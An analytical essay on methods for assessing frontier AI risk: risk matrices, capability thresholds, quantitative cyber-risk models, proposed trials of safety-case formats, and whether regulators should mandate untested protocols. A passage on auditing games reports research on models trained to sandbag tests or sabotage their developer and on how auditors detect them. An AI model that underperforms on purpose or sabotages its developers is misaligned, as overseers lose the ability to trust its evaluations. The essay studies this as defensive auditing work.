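Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks mainly on capability thresholds, so risk matrices are not the usual method among frontier AI developers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of capability thresholds as typical industry practice.

The EU's code of practice takes the same approach to the most important decision, which is whether a risk is acceptable. Developers may use a matrix to estimate a risk, but for this decision the code normally requires tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers can choose to add risk estimates to a tier's definition.

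The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), comes closer to a matrix. It gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Severity is calculated from how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins, with no separate term for how many people it hurts. Multiplying also lets one factor offset another. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a very unlikely hazard with the worst scores for severity and observability gets 16 (1 × 4 × 4), the same as a very likely hazard that scores 2 on both (4 × 2 × 2).

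Capability thresholds avoid these reversals because they don't combine likelihood with severity, but they leave likelihood out almost entirely. Two models that can both help with a biological attack would reach the same threshold even if only vetted scientists could use one and anyone could use the other. Murray and colleagues object that a developer who doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

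### The case for a rough tool

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says that matrices have many limitations but can get timely results from a workshop and present complex information concisely. In *The Matrix Reloaded*, the consultancy Risktec values them for starting discussions and building a common understanding of the risks, but warns that people can use a matrix to justify a decision they have already made. When Bratvold presented the critique at an industry event, practitioners replied that matrices were still good for communication. He answered that they lead to "the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

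Talbot also objects that the matrices Cox criticised had poorly defined categories. Clear definitions should help people choose the same band, but they won't prevent reversals, since risks A and B above have exact numbers and the matrix still ranks them in the wrong order. The claim about discussion is more plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing the same meeting with and without the grid.

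The best defence of risk matrices is that nobody has the numbers a better method would need. If experts can only place a probability between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand, rounding it into a fivefold band adds fairly little error. A matrix with such bands, labelled accordingly, may then be about as precise as the evidence allows. The defence is weaker for the common matrix with scores of 1 to 5, because those scores add an avoidable error. It also applies only if people remember that "unlikely" is still a rough numerical estimate.

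### Whether quantitative estimates are better

The main alternative is to estimate the numbers anyway and show how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated the expected damage per year as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 120 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $38.4 million. A risk matrix might well show no change, but multiplying the estimates shows how much of the increase comes from each factor.

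The calculation is sound, but the inputs are mostly opinions. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts what an AI model's scores on two tests implied about each factor. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

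On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such gaps multiply, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

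Oddly, AI also appeared to reduce the risk in two of the modelled scenarios. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why AI risk models are hard to validate. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to model haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no one can show a model is valid without checking it against outcomes.

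They also criticize the usual assumption that the steps in an attack are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is about 3%. But a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If the same underlying ability determined success at every step, the chance would be 50%. An error of that size could easily be larger than the errors caused by a coarse matrix.

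Jackson and colleagues suggest varying each input to see which ones change the answer, testing parts of a model separately, or comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for some decisions. These partial checks can expose a fragile model, but several models could give the same wrong answer because they share a mistake.

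One of the few comparisons between experts' rankings of AI risks and real incidents comes from computer security. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared the votes of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 incidents from public databases. Agreement was weak, with a kappa of about 0.20 and a 90% interval that included zero, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

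Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, gave the experts' votes three times the weight of the incidents in the final ranking. That may be reasonable, because the incidents are a poor test of the experts' judgment. They show how often something was reported, whereas the experts were judging importance. Software also sorted the incidents into categories, and only 13% of those it assigned to one category belonged there. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but it gives little reason to assume they were right.

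Quantitative estimates of AI risk are thus no better validated than matrices, and researchers have studied their readers less. Their advantage is that researchers can test them against events. If a model predicts that successful phishing attacks will double within a year, researchers can check the prediction, provided they can count the attacks. They can't test a rating of "unlikely" and "high impact" in the same way unless the raters first define those terms.

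## How the effect on judgment accuracy could be tested

A company that relies on an untested safety standard is already running an experiment, since it will learn only later whether the systems it approved were safe. Graydon and Holloway made this point in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* about standards for safety-critical software, such as the programs that control aircraft. They added that the experiment is unplanned, and unlikely to be conclusive, unless someone collects well-chosen data along the way.

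Their paper grew out of a 2014 workshop, where people meant different things when they said a standard "works". They might have meant that it reduces uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevents particular mistakes, keeps incompetent developers out, or gives certifiers leverage to demand changes. An experiment on judgment accuracy can show whether a protocol helps people tell safe systems from unsafe ones, but not whether it gives a regulator more leverage.

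### A trial of three formats

In the most direct test, all reviewers would receive the same evidence about an AI system, but some would see it as a safety case, some as a risk report, and some as an unsorted file of test results, red-team notes and incident logs. The organisers would assign the formats at random, because people who choose to work with safety cases may already be better reviewers.

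Researchers might prepare 12 files, each about a different system, in two versions: one sound, and one with a planted flaw serious enough to undermine the conclusion. For instance, the red team might have attacked an older version of the safeguards, or the testers might have worked only in English although the system will be sold worldwide. Every format includes the same statement of what the system is for and how safe it is supposed to be, and a careful reader could find the flaw in any format. No reviewer sees both versions of a file, and half the files each reviewer gets are flawed. Reviewers know that some files contain planted flaws, but not how many.

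Each reviewer first reads a file alone, lists any serious problems and states a probability that the file is sound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also recommends independent first readings, to avoid groupthink. Three reviewers who read the same file in the same format then discuss it, and each gives a final list and probability. The discussion is included because Artner and colleagues complained that experiments on SATs had generally tested individuals.

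The organisers would record five things:

- Flaws found: the share of flawed files in which the reviewer names the planted flaw. Rejecting the file for some other reason doesn't count.
- False alarms: the share of sound files that the reviewer rejects.
- Brier score, for the stated probability that the file is sound.
- Agreement: how often two reviewers of the same file reach the same verdict.
- Hours spent.

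*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar plan for a trial of whether AI feedback helps people review scientific papers. The comparison group gets the same amount of extra time without the AI, so extra time can't explain a benefit. The researchers will treat the results as evidence of a net benefit only if reviewers detect more major issues without making more unsupported major criticisms or more "harmful changes in judgment". A harmful change occurs when a reviewer correctly identifies a problem and later drops it or plays it down without good reason. Such changes would be worth measuring for safety cases too, because a fluent argument might lead someone to drop a correct doubt.

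A trial of readers would not test Greenblatt's main objection to safety cases, which concerns how writing one affects the author's thinking. To test that, the organisers could give teams of writers the raw files, including the flaws, and randomly assign each team a format. They would then count how many flaws the writers noticed and how many they left out of the document entirely, which would prevent reviewers from finding them.

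### Confidence without accuracy

The results below are invented. Each format has 100 verdicts, on 50 flawed files and 50 sound ones. For simplicity, everyone in a group is equally confident, and reviewers reject a flawed file only if they have found its flaw.

| Measure | Unsorted file | Safety case | Risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found (of 50) | 30 | 22 | 38 |
| False alarms (of 50) | 15 | 7 | 18 |
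| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Stated confidence in the verdict | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Pairs of reviewers who agree | 55% | 63% | 59% |
| Hours per file | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The safety case group gets no more verdicts right than people with an unsorted file, and its Brier score is the worst of the three: 0.65 × 0.1² + 0.35 × 0.9² = 0.29. Answering 50% every time would give a better score, 0.25. But the group is also the fastest and most confident, agrees most often and raises the fewest false alarms, so anyone who measured only those things would call the format a success.

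Agreement rises here only because the reviewers approve more files. The figures assume that reviewers judge independently and that all files of one kind are equally hard. The safety-case group also makes different mistakes, missing 28 flaws compared with 20 for the unsorted group. If a missed flaw is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 287 for the safety case, 215 for the unsorted file and 138 for the risk report. The organisers should agree on that weighting before they see any results, or each side will pick the measure that favours it.

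### How many reviewers it would take

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the conventional 5% threshold, that requires about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Size of effect (d) | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.43 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 393 |

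The ACH experiment with British analysts found a difference of 0.43, but it had 25 people per group, less than a third of the 85 it needed. Testing three formats with 85 reviewers each would need 255 people. Correcting for the three comparisons between formats would increase that by about a third.

Few people are qualified to review the safety of a frontier model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. Students are easier to recruit but may not judge as professionals do. Graydon and Holloway suggested a shared pool of experimental subjects, with companies letting employees volunteer their time, much as professionals already do to review papers. The pool should include the executives and board members who make the decisions, since they may not understand a format that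 suits safety engineers.

Giving each reviewer several files also helps. If a reviewer judges k files, and scores by the same person on different files have a correlation of ρ, the number of reviewers needed shrinks by a factor of:

(1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

If each reviewer judges six files and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is a third, so each group needs about 29 reviewers instead of 85. Each additional file reduces that number by less, because more files don't average out the differences between reviewers. Even with unlimited files, each group would need 17 reviewers.

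The study would need even fewer people if every reviewer used all three formats, on different files. Each person's judgments could then be compared across formats, and about 34 people would be enough if each judged two files per format. However, someone who has just read a safety case may look for the same structure in the next unsorted file, which would hide part of the difference between formats. These estimates also apply only to judgments made before discussion, because the answers of three people who have talked to each other are no longer independent.

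If each file takes a working day to review, 34 reviewers would spend about 1,600 hours in total, or ten person-months. The outside review of DeepMind's single safety case took about four person-months.

### Planted flaws

In a study described in *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found on average about three of the errors or fewer. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that attempts to improve peer review have had mixed results in randomised trials, which is a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking format will help.

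With AI, researchers can plant flaws on a much larger scale. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn experiments from published machine-learning papers into short proposals. The models then altered one detail in each proposal, typically changing 2% of the text, so that the experiment no longer properly supported its claim. The researchers showed AI models 1,858 pairs of original and altered proposals, each in both orders, and asked them to pick the sounder one. Anthropic's Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

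The test subjects were models, but several of the results are relevant to a trial with people. One is that someone has to check that the flaws are really flaws. People with graduate training in the field examined 210 pairs and accepted 166. After adjusting for the unusually hard sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the full set was valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the change was arguably a legitimate alternative. A trial that skipped this check would penalise reviewers for correctly accepting a harmless change.

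Telling the models that one proposal contained a flaw also made them better at finding it, so reviewers who know about planted flaws will probably catch more flaws than they would at work. The comparison between formats can still be fair because every group gets the same warning, but the detection rate would not be a reliable estimate of real performance.

Models also did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when they scored each proposal alone than when they saw the pair. A board normally reviews one file at a time, so the trial should present files the same way.

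When models chose the flawed proposal, they had often noticed the problem and then dismissed it as standard practice, or trusted the flawed version because it was more specific. Safety cases tend to be specific and follow a standard form. It is not known whether people react the same way, but the organisers could find out by recording separately whether a reviewer noticed a flaw and whether it changed the verdict.

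### Models with known faults

Researchers can plant the fault in an AI model instead of a document. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Several groups have run such games since 2025.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The other three did not, but had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Labelling every model as deliberately underperforming would have done just as well, which shows why a trial needs to include models that aren't. Taylor and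 colleagues warn that one team of auditors is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a whole protocol. The researchers took three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, and ran a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. A human auditor, working from an AI agent's transcripts, identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each harmless model. In its own summary, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the damning examples were hard to find among thousands of transcripts.

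That is good evidence that the human added something. Still, a person guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

AI agents can run many more trials than human auditors, because a person who has learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it again. Anthropic's agents found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the system combined the findings of many agents. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an agent investigate each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool.

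Some tools that produced good clues when tested separately did not help the agent, because it ignored them, couldn't separate signal from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion. All 56 models had a problem to find, and the agent could make ten guesses about each, so the success rates don't reflect false alarms. Anthropic notes that agents also fail in ways people don't, such as losing track during a long investigation. Agents could still screen many formats cheaply, and human reviewers could then test the most promising two or three.

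To connect this work to the trial of formats, an evaluator could audit ten models, five of them faulty, and write up each audit in all three formats. Reviewers would judge the models rather than the documents. Some audits would miss the fault, so the trial would also show which format makes reviewers suitably wary of a clean result. The main doubt is whether faults that researchers insert deliberately resemble those that arise by accident.

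### Forecasts that events will settle

Reviewers can also forecast what will happen to a real system, such as whether an outside team will break the safeguard within a month or whether the developer will have to withdraw a feature. Nobody has to invent a flaw, and the forecasts can be checked against what actually happens. If every group answers the same questions, none can gain an advantage in accuracy scores by sticking to easy ones, which Artner and colleagues feared.

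Suppose safety cases raise reviewers' estimates that safeguards will hold from 0.7 to 0.8. If a safeguard holds, their Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.04, but if it fails, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.64. Safety cases therefore improve accuracy only if more than 75% of such safeguards hold. Thirty reviewers forecasting a hundred events might establish that, but a thousand reviewers forecasting one event couldn't, because the result would depend too much on luck.

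### Comparing explanations

Habli and colleagues would have researchers write down rival theories of how a safety case changes what people do, including unfavourable ones, and look for results that fit one better than another. Three theories about AI safety cases would predict different results in the trial:

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Setting out the argument exposes gaps | Reviewers find more flaws of inference, such as a worldwide claim based on tests in English, but no more errors in the evidence itself |
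| A polished argument persuades | Reviewers are more confident, miss more flaws of both kinds and drop correct doubts |
| Independent reading does most of the work | Format matters little, but combining three private lists finds many more flaws than one list does |

The organisers would need to plant both gaps in reasoning and errors in the evidence, so that the results could be useful even if the average were disappointing. For example, if safety cases made the gaps easier to spot but hid the errors, a company could keep the argument and have someone else check the raw data.

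Habli and colleagues give the example of an aviation study that would compare a safety case with a table of hazards and with free-text records. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count software-related safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but would help with an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the taxiway. If so, an average across both systems would misstate the benefit for each. AI trials should likewise include familiar and novel systems.

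Habli and colleagues concede that such a study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. They think case studies of engineers at work are more feasible, though less conclusive.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

None of these designs measures whether a protocol prevents catastrophes, which is what people most want to know. If the chance of a catastrophe is r in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% shows that if no catastrophe is seen in n trials, the upper bound on r is about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

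Outcomes alone can't validate a protocol against catastrophes. Suppose twelve developers each keep four models in use for a year without a catastrophe. The upper bound on the yearly risk per model is then 3/48, or about 6%. Showing that the risk is below the one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would take 30 million model-years without a catastrophe, all with similar models. Comparing developers that use the protocol with those that don't is even less feasible, because both groups would probably report zero catastrophes.

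The same arithmetic limits tests that use planted flaws. Reviewers who catch all 30 serious flaws in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 flawed files.

Graydon and Holloway describe two partial ways around the problem. One is to test the parts of a standard separately. For example, if audits miss the hidden fault in 10% of faulty models and reviewers accept 20% of those mistaken audits, then 2% of faulty models get through, provided the two failures are independent. But if the subtlest faults produce the most convincing audits, the figure could be as high as 10%, so someone also has to test the parts together.

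The other way is to test conditions that a standard must meet to work. If reviewers can't find plain errors in a safety case, there is little reason to trust them to find subtle ones. Another such test is whether assessors agree. Graydon points out that if their answers differ widely, some of them must be wrong, though assessors who give similar answers may all be wrong. Failing such a test can be decisive, but passing shows only that the protocol has avoided the failures somebody thought to look for.

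Intermediate measures can still show which of two formats leads to fewer missed flaws, whether reviewers are more often right when they are more confident, and how much a verdict depends on the reviewer. A board could use these results even without knowing the yearly probability of disaster.

### Testing in ordinary use

Heuer said he would ignore any test of ACH that didn't replicate real use. The best reply is to test it in real use. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials, 20 of which did this by having reviewers work on manuscripts that authors had submitted in the usual way.

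An institute could test how a protocol affects judgment accuracy by introducing it to review teams in stages, in random order. For example, an institute with eight teams could start them all on its current format, then each quarter pick two at random to switch to safety cases. By the third quarter, four teams would have switched and four would not have, and the institute could compare the two groups on models of the same generation. Comparing results before and after a switch would mix up the effect of the format with the effects of other changes, including changes in the models. Comparing organisations that use a protocol with those that don't would also be much weaker, because careful developers may both follow standards and build safer systems.

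Hospitals have used this design, called a stepped-wedge trial. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes one in which surgical units in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the World Health Organization's safety checklist in random order. The ethics committee treated the trial as a service improvement and did not require patients' consent. According to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, total complications fell significantly among the trial's 4,475 cases.

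The review also found serious weaknesses. Only five specialties took part, and the operations with the checklist were more often emergencies. The researchers also left out the 25.6% of operations in the checklist period where staff had not complied. If rushed teams were most likely to skip the checklist, leaving them out would make it look more effective than it was. An AI institute should count every file assigned to the new format, however badly the team followed it, to measure how the format would perform as a standard.

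Real files rarely come with known answers, so the institute would mix in a few with planted flaws and ask for forecasts on the rest. Someone outside the teams would keep the list of planted flaws and make sure no release decision rested on a doctored file. Eight teams is a small number, so several institutes or companies would probably have to pool their results. Companies may not want to reveal how often their reviewers miss problems, so Graydon and Holloway suggested a trusted broker who would collect the data, remove the names and pass it on to researchers under agreed terms.

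## Whether to require a protocol while its tests are still running

A trial in ordinary use might take a year. A regulator could wait for the result before requiring the protocol, or require it now and withdraw it if the trial goes badly. Requiring it now gains a year of benefits if the protocol works, but makes sense only if the regulator would really withdraw it after a failed trial.

### A worked example

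Suppose a regulator planning for the next five years is considering a protocol that has a 60% chance of helping, worth +10 a year, and a 40% chance of doing harm, worth −8 a year. A one-year test would show whether it helps or harms. These numbers are invented.

If the regulator tests first, it gains nothing in the first year and then uses the protocol for four years only if it helps. That is worth 0.6 × 10 × 4 = 24.

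If the regulator adopts the protocol at once, the first year is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. A helpful protocol then adds the same 24 as before, but a harmful one goes on doing damage unless someone withdraws it. If *w* is the chance that the regulator withdraws a protocol found to be harmful, the expected damage over the last four years is 0.4 × 8 × 4 × (1 − *w*). Adopting at once is therefore worth:

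26.8 − 12.8(1 − *w*)

This is 26.8 if withdrawal is certain, 20.4 if it is 50% likely, and 14 if it never happens. Adopting at once is better than testing first only if *w*, the probability of withdrawal, is above about 78%.

That figure is hard to reach, because *w* also includes the chance that anyone runs the test once the protocol is in place. If the test has an 80% chance of being run and a bad result has a 90% chance of leading to withdrawal, *w* is only 72%.

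The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Adopting at once wins if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| The protocol has a 50% chance of helping | 94% |
| The protocol has an 80% chance of helping | 0% |
| The regulator plans for ten years | 90% |
| The test takes two years | 42% |
| The test gives the right answer only 80% of the time | 49% |
| After a good test, there is only an 80% chance of adoption | 41% |

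The decision depends most on how likely the protocol is to help. If that likelihood is 80%, adopting at once is justified even if there is only a small chance that the protocol would later be withdrawn. Below 44%, the first year does more harm than good on average, so waiting is always better. The National Academies committee thought that theory alone couldn't show whether structured analytic techniques would help or hinder analysts, which suggests a figure closer to 50% for an untested protocol.

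The last row of the table gives the best argument for requiring a protocol before its tests are finished. If political interest fades while the tests are running, a good protocol may never become a standard.

### Whether regulators withdraw what doesn't work

Intelligence agencies have not withdrawn SATs. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) described them in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* as still the agencies' main defence against errors of judgment. American agencies kept promoting them in the following years, despite the unfavourable experiments on ACH. Those experiments did not firmly establish harm, so a manager could reasonably have kept the other techniques, and perhaps ACH too. This weakens the example as evidence about *w*. But the agencies had never run the larger tests that might have forced a decision.

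The FBI dropped one forensic technique because of evidence. From the early 1980s, its laboratory compared trace elements in the lead of bullets from crime scenes with those in bullets linked to a suspect. In 2002 it asked the National Research Council to review the chemistry, the statistics and the interpretation separately. In its 2004 report, the council approved of the instruments but raised concerns about what a match meant. The laboratory suspended the tests, studied the recommendations for 14 months, and ended the tests in 2005. According to the FBI (2007), the main reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could say definitively how significant a match was.

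By then the bureau had used the technique in about 2,500 cases, and prosecutors had introduced the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them. In 2007, after reporters and the Innocence Project found questionable testimony, the bureau began another search for affected convictions. It had withdrawn the technique after two decades of use, which couldn't undo the earlier decisions. The technique was probably also easier to withdraw than a safety standard would be, because the laboratory did only about a hundred of these examinations a year.

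The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a less clear example. It had rated nuclear plants since 1980 under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (NRC, 1999), but suspended the programme in 1998 and later ended it officially. There had been complaints about its oversight of reactors, which an NRC paper (1999) called "frequently subjective" and at times unpredictable. But Callan (1998), in *Suspension of the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance Program*, traces the suspension to issues raised in the Senate and at a meeting with stakeholders, so outside pressure may have mattered more than any measurement of the ratings' accuracy. The NRC still piloted the replacement at thirteen plants (NRC, 2000) and used an interim review at the others.

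Even a clear instruction to stop may not end a practice. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* cites national guidance that clinicians should not predict suicide by sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. In April 2025, in a passage quoted by Healthcare Conferences UK, NHS England said this practice was "still widespread". It pointed out that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated at low or no risk at their last contact.

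The ratings could still carry some information despite that figure. If clinicians rated 95% of patients as low risk, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths and would have a death rate nearly five times that of the low-risk group. But a low rating would still be a poor reason to think that someone was safe. For the worked example, this means *w* should measure whether people stop using a protocol, which may take much longer than withdrawing it on paper.

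These cases are too few and too different to give a value for *w*. They show that evidence can lead to withdrawal, but they don't justify assuming a 78% chance of it. AI companies can abandon their own rules quickly. Anthropic dropped its "affirmative case" requirement, for instance, but not because a trial had shown that such cases mislead people. A company that can drop a protocol this easily might also drop a helpful one.

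### The surgical safety checklist

Surgeons adopted a checklist because the evidence for it was promising, but the results were disappointing when a government pushed every hospital to use it. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks of the paper's publication.

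From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after hospitals adopted the checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
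| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Outpatient operations, before | 9.9% | 61.0% |

Both falls were statistically significant in the first study, but neither was in Ontario. The checklist may still have helped there, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the small fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the operations after adoption. But the interval rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

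Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, thought Ontario's staff hadn't really used the checklist. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he wrote that "gaming is universal" and that true compliance must have been far below the reported 98%. He explained in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the checklist is meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training and support. Hospitals in a successful Michigan project on infections had first spent five months preparing.

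Urbach and colleagues also thought poor adherence might be the explanation. They cited a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell only for patients whose checklists were fully completed, though staff may have been more likely to skip items in the riskiest cases.

Atul Gawande, who helped lead the 2009 study, also suggested that the Ontario study might have covered too few operations, included too many simple cases and allowed too little time, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*. His point about simple cases has some merit, since most of the operations were outpatient. But the fall in the inpatient death rate, from 1.71% to 1.58%, wasn't significant either, and the results were similar when the researchers used longer periods.

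The first study may also have overstated the benefit. Urbach and colleagues point out that people may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes. Hospitals are also more likely to publish successes than failures. In the 2009 study, deaths at the four hospitals in high-income countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance (p = .18). Deaths fell more in poorer countries, so the evidence was weakest for places like Ontario, although complications fell significantly in both groups.

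Later research hasn't settled the matter. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* that complications fell in the randomised Norwegian trial. *Safety of surgery*, a review of meta-analyses, found that they consistently reported fewer deaths and complications, but it rated confidence in them as "critically low".

The first lesson for AI is that a test among volunteers may not predict what happens under a mandate. Suppose compulsory use halved the benefit in the worked example, from 10 to 5 a year, but left the harm at 8. The first year would then be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2, and adopting at once would be worse than waiting for the test results, even if the regulator always withdrew bad standards.

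Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" and said he had first assumed something was wrong with the study. He may well be right about Ontario, but if a protocol's supporters can blame every bad result on poor implementation, regulators may never withdraw it. A regulator could guard against this by stating before the test what result would lead to withdrawal, and by sending observers to check whether people follow the protocol.

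### Rules between waiting and adopting

A regulator could also give the standard an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to make the case for renewal. In the worked example, if an expiry date raised *w* from 50% to 90%, the value of adopting at once would rise from 20.4 to 25.5, which is better than waiting. But a helpful standard might also lapse through neglect or lobbying. A 10% chance of that would reduce the value by 2.4 and make waiting slightly better again. The expiry date would also achieve little if the regulator could renew the standard without evidence, so the rule should specify the test that the protocol has to pass.

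In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed that independent researchers, working within a body set up by the EU's AI Act, update the standards for evaluating general-purpose models about every twelve months, or sooner if someone raised a serious concern. These researchers would also vet outside evaluators, audit evaluations and identify cases in which a standard would not improve safety.

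Frequent updates would keep a standard current with the technology, but they can't replace testing. A taskforce could revise its standards every year based on what seemed sensible, as intelligence agencies did when they added to their list of structured analytic techniques. Paskov and colleagues themselves warn that standards could create a false sense of security, especially since it will be hard to assess whether they work. Their paper leaves surveys and impact evaluations of the taskforce to future research.

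They asked for evaluations with internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (being easy for different organisations to run). The EU's code of practice now requires the first three, though these concern how well a test measures a model, not how accurate a review board's judgments are. In Britain, the AI Security Institute plans to develop best practice before formal standards, which at least leaves time for a test between the two.

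Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would let regulators use evaluations now but make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind them. For an existing model, a developer would have to explain why it believes that:

- it has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones;
- its testers got the model to show its full abilities.

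Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop development. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would halt if the justifications were inadequate.

This rule is much stricter than it first appears. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, particularly for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative, so enforcing the rule in full could stop much of frontier development. The rule also relies on the outside experts to recognise a bad justification, and their accuracy is as untested as a review board's. Requiring companies only to publish their assumptions is easier to defend. A company citing a safety case could be required to state, for example, that it assumes its reviewers would have noticed a serious flaw, and to give its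 evidence for that assumption.

The EU code partly does this, since it requires developers to justify to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The California and New York laws require developers only to describe their approach.

### Whether a bad result should count for more

Barnett and Thiergart say that development should stop if an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, but that a result suggesting the model is harmless counts only if the evaluation's assumptions hold. This difference makes sense for tests of dangerous abilities, because completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, while failing may only mean that the testers did a poor job.

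This asymmetry is weaker in tests of protocols. If reviewers do worse with safety cases in one trial, the cause may be chance or bad training, just as a good result may come from unusually keen volunteers. The amount of evidence required for or against a protocol should therefore depend on the consequences of being wrong in each case.

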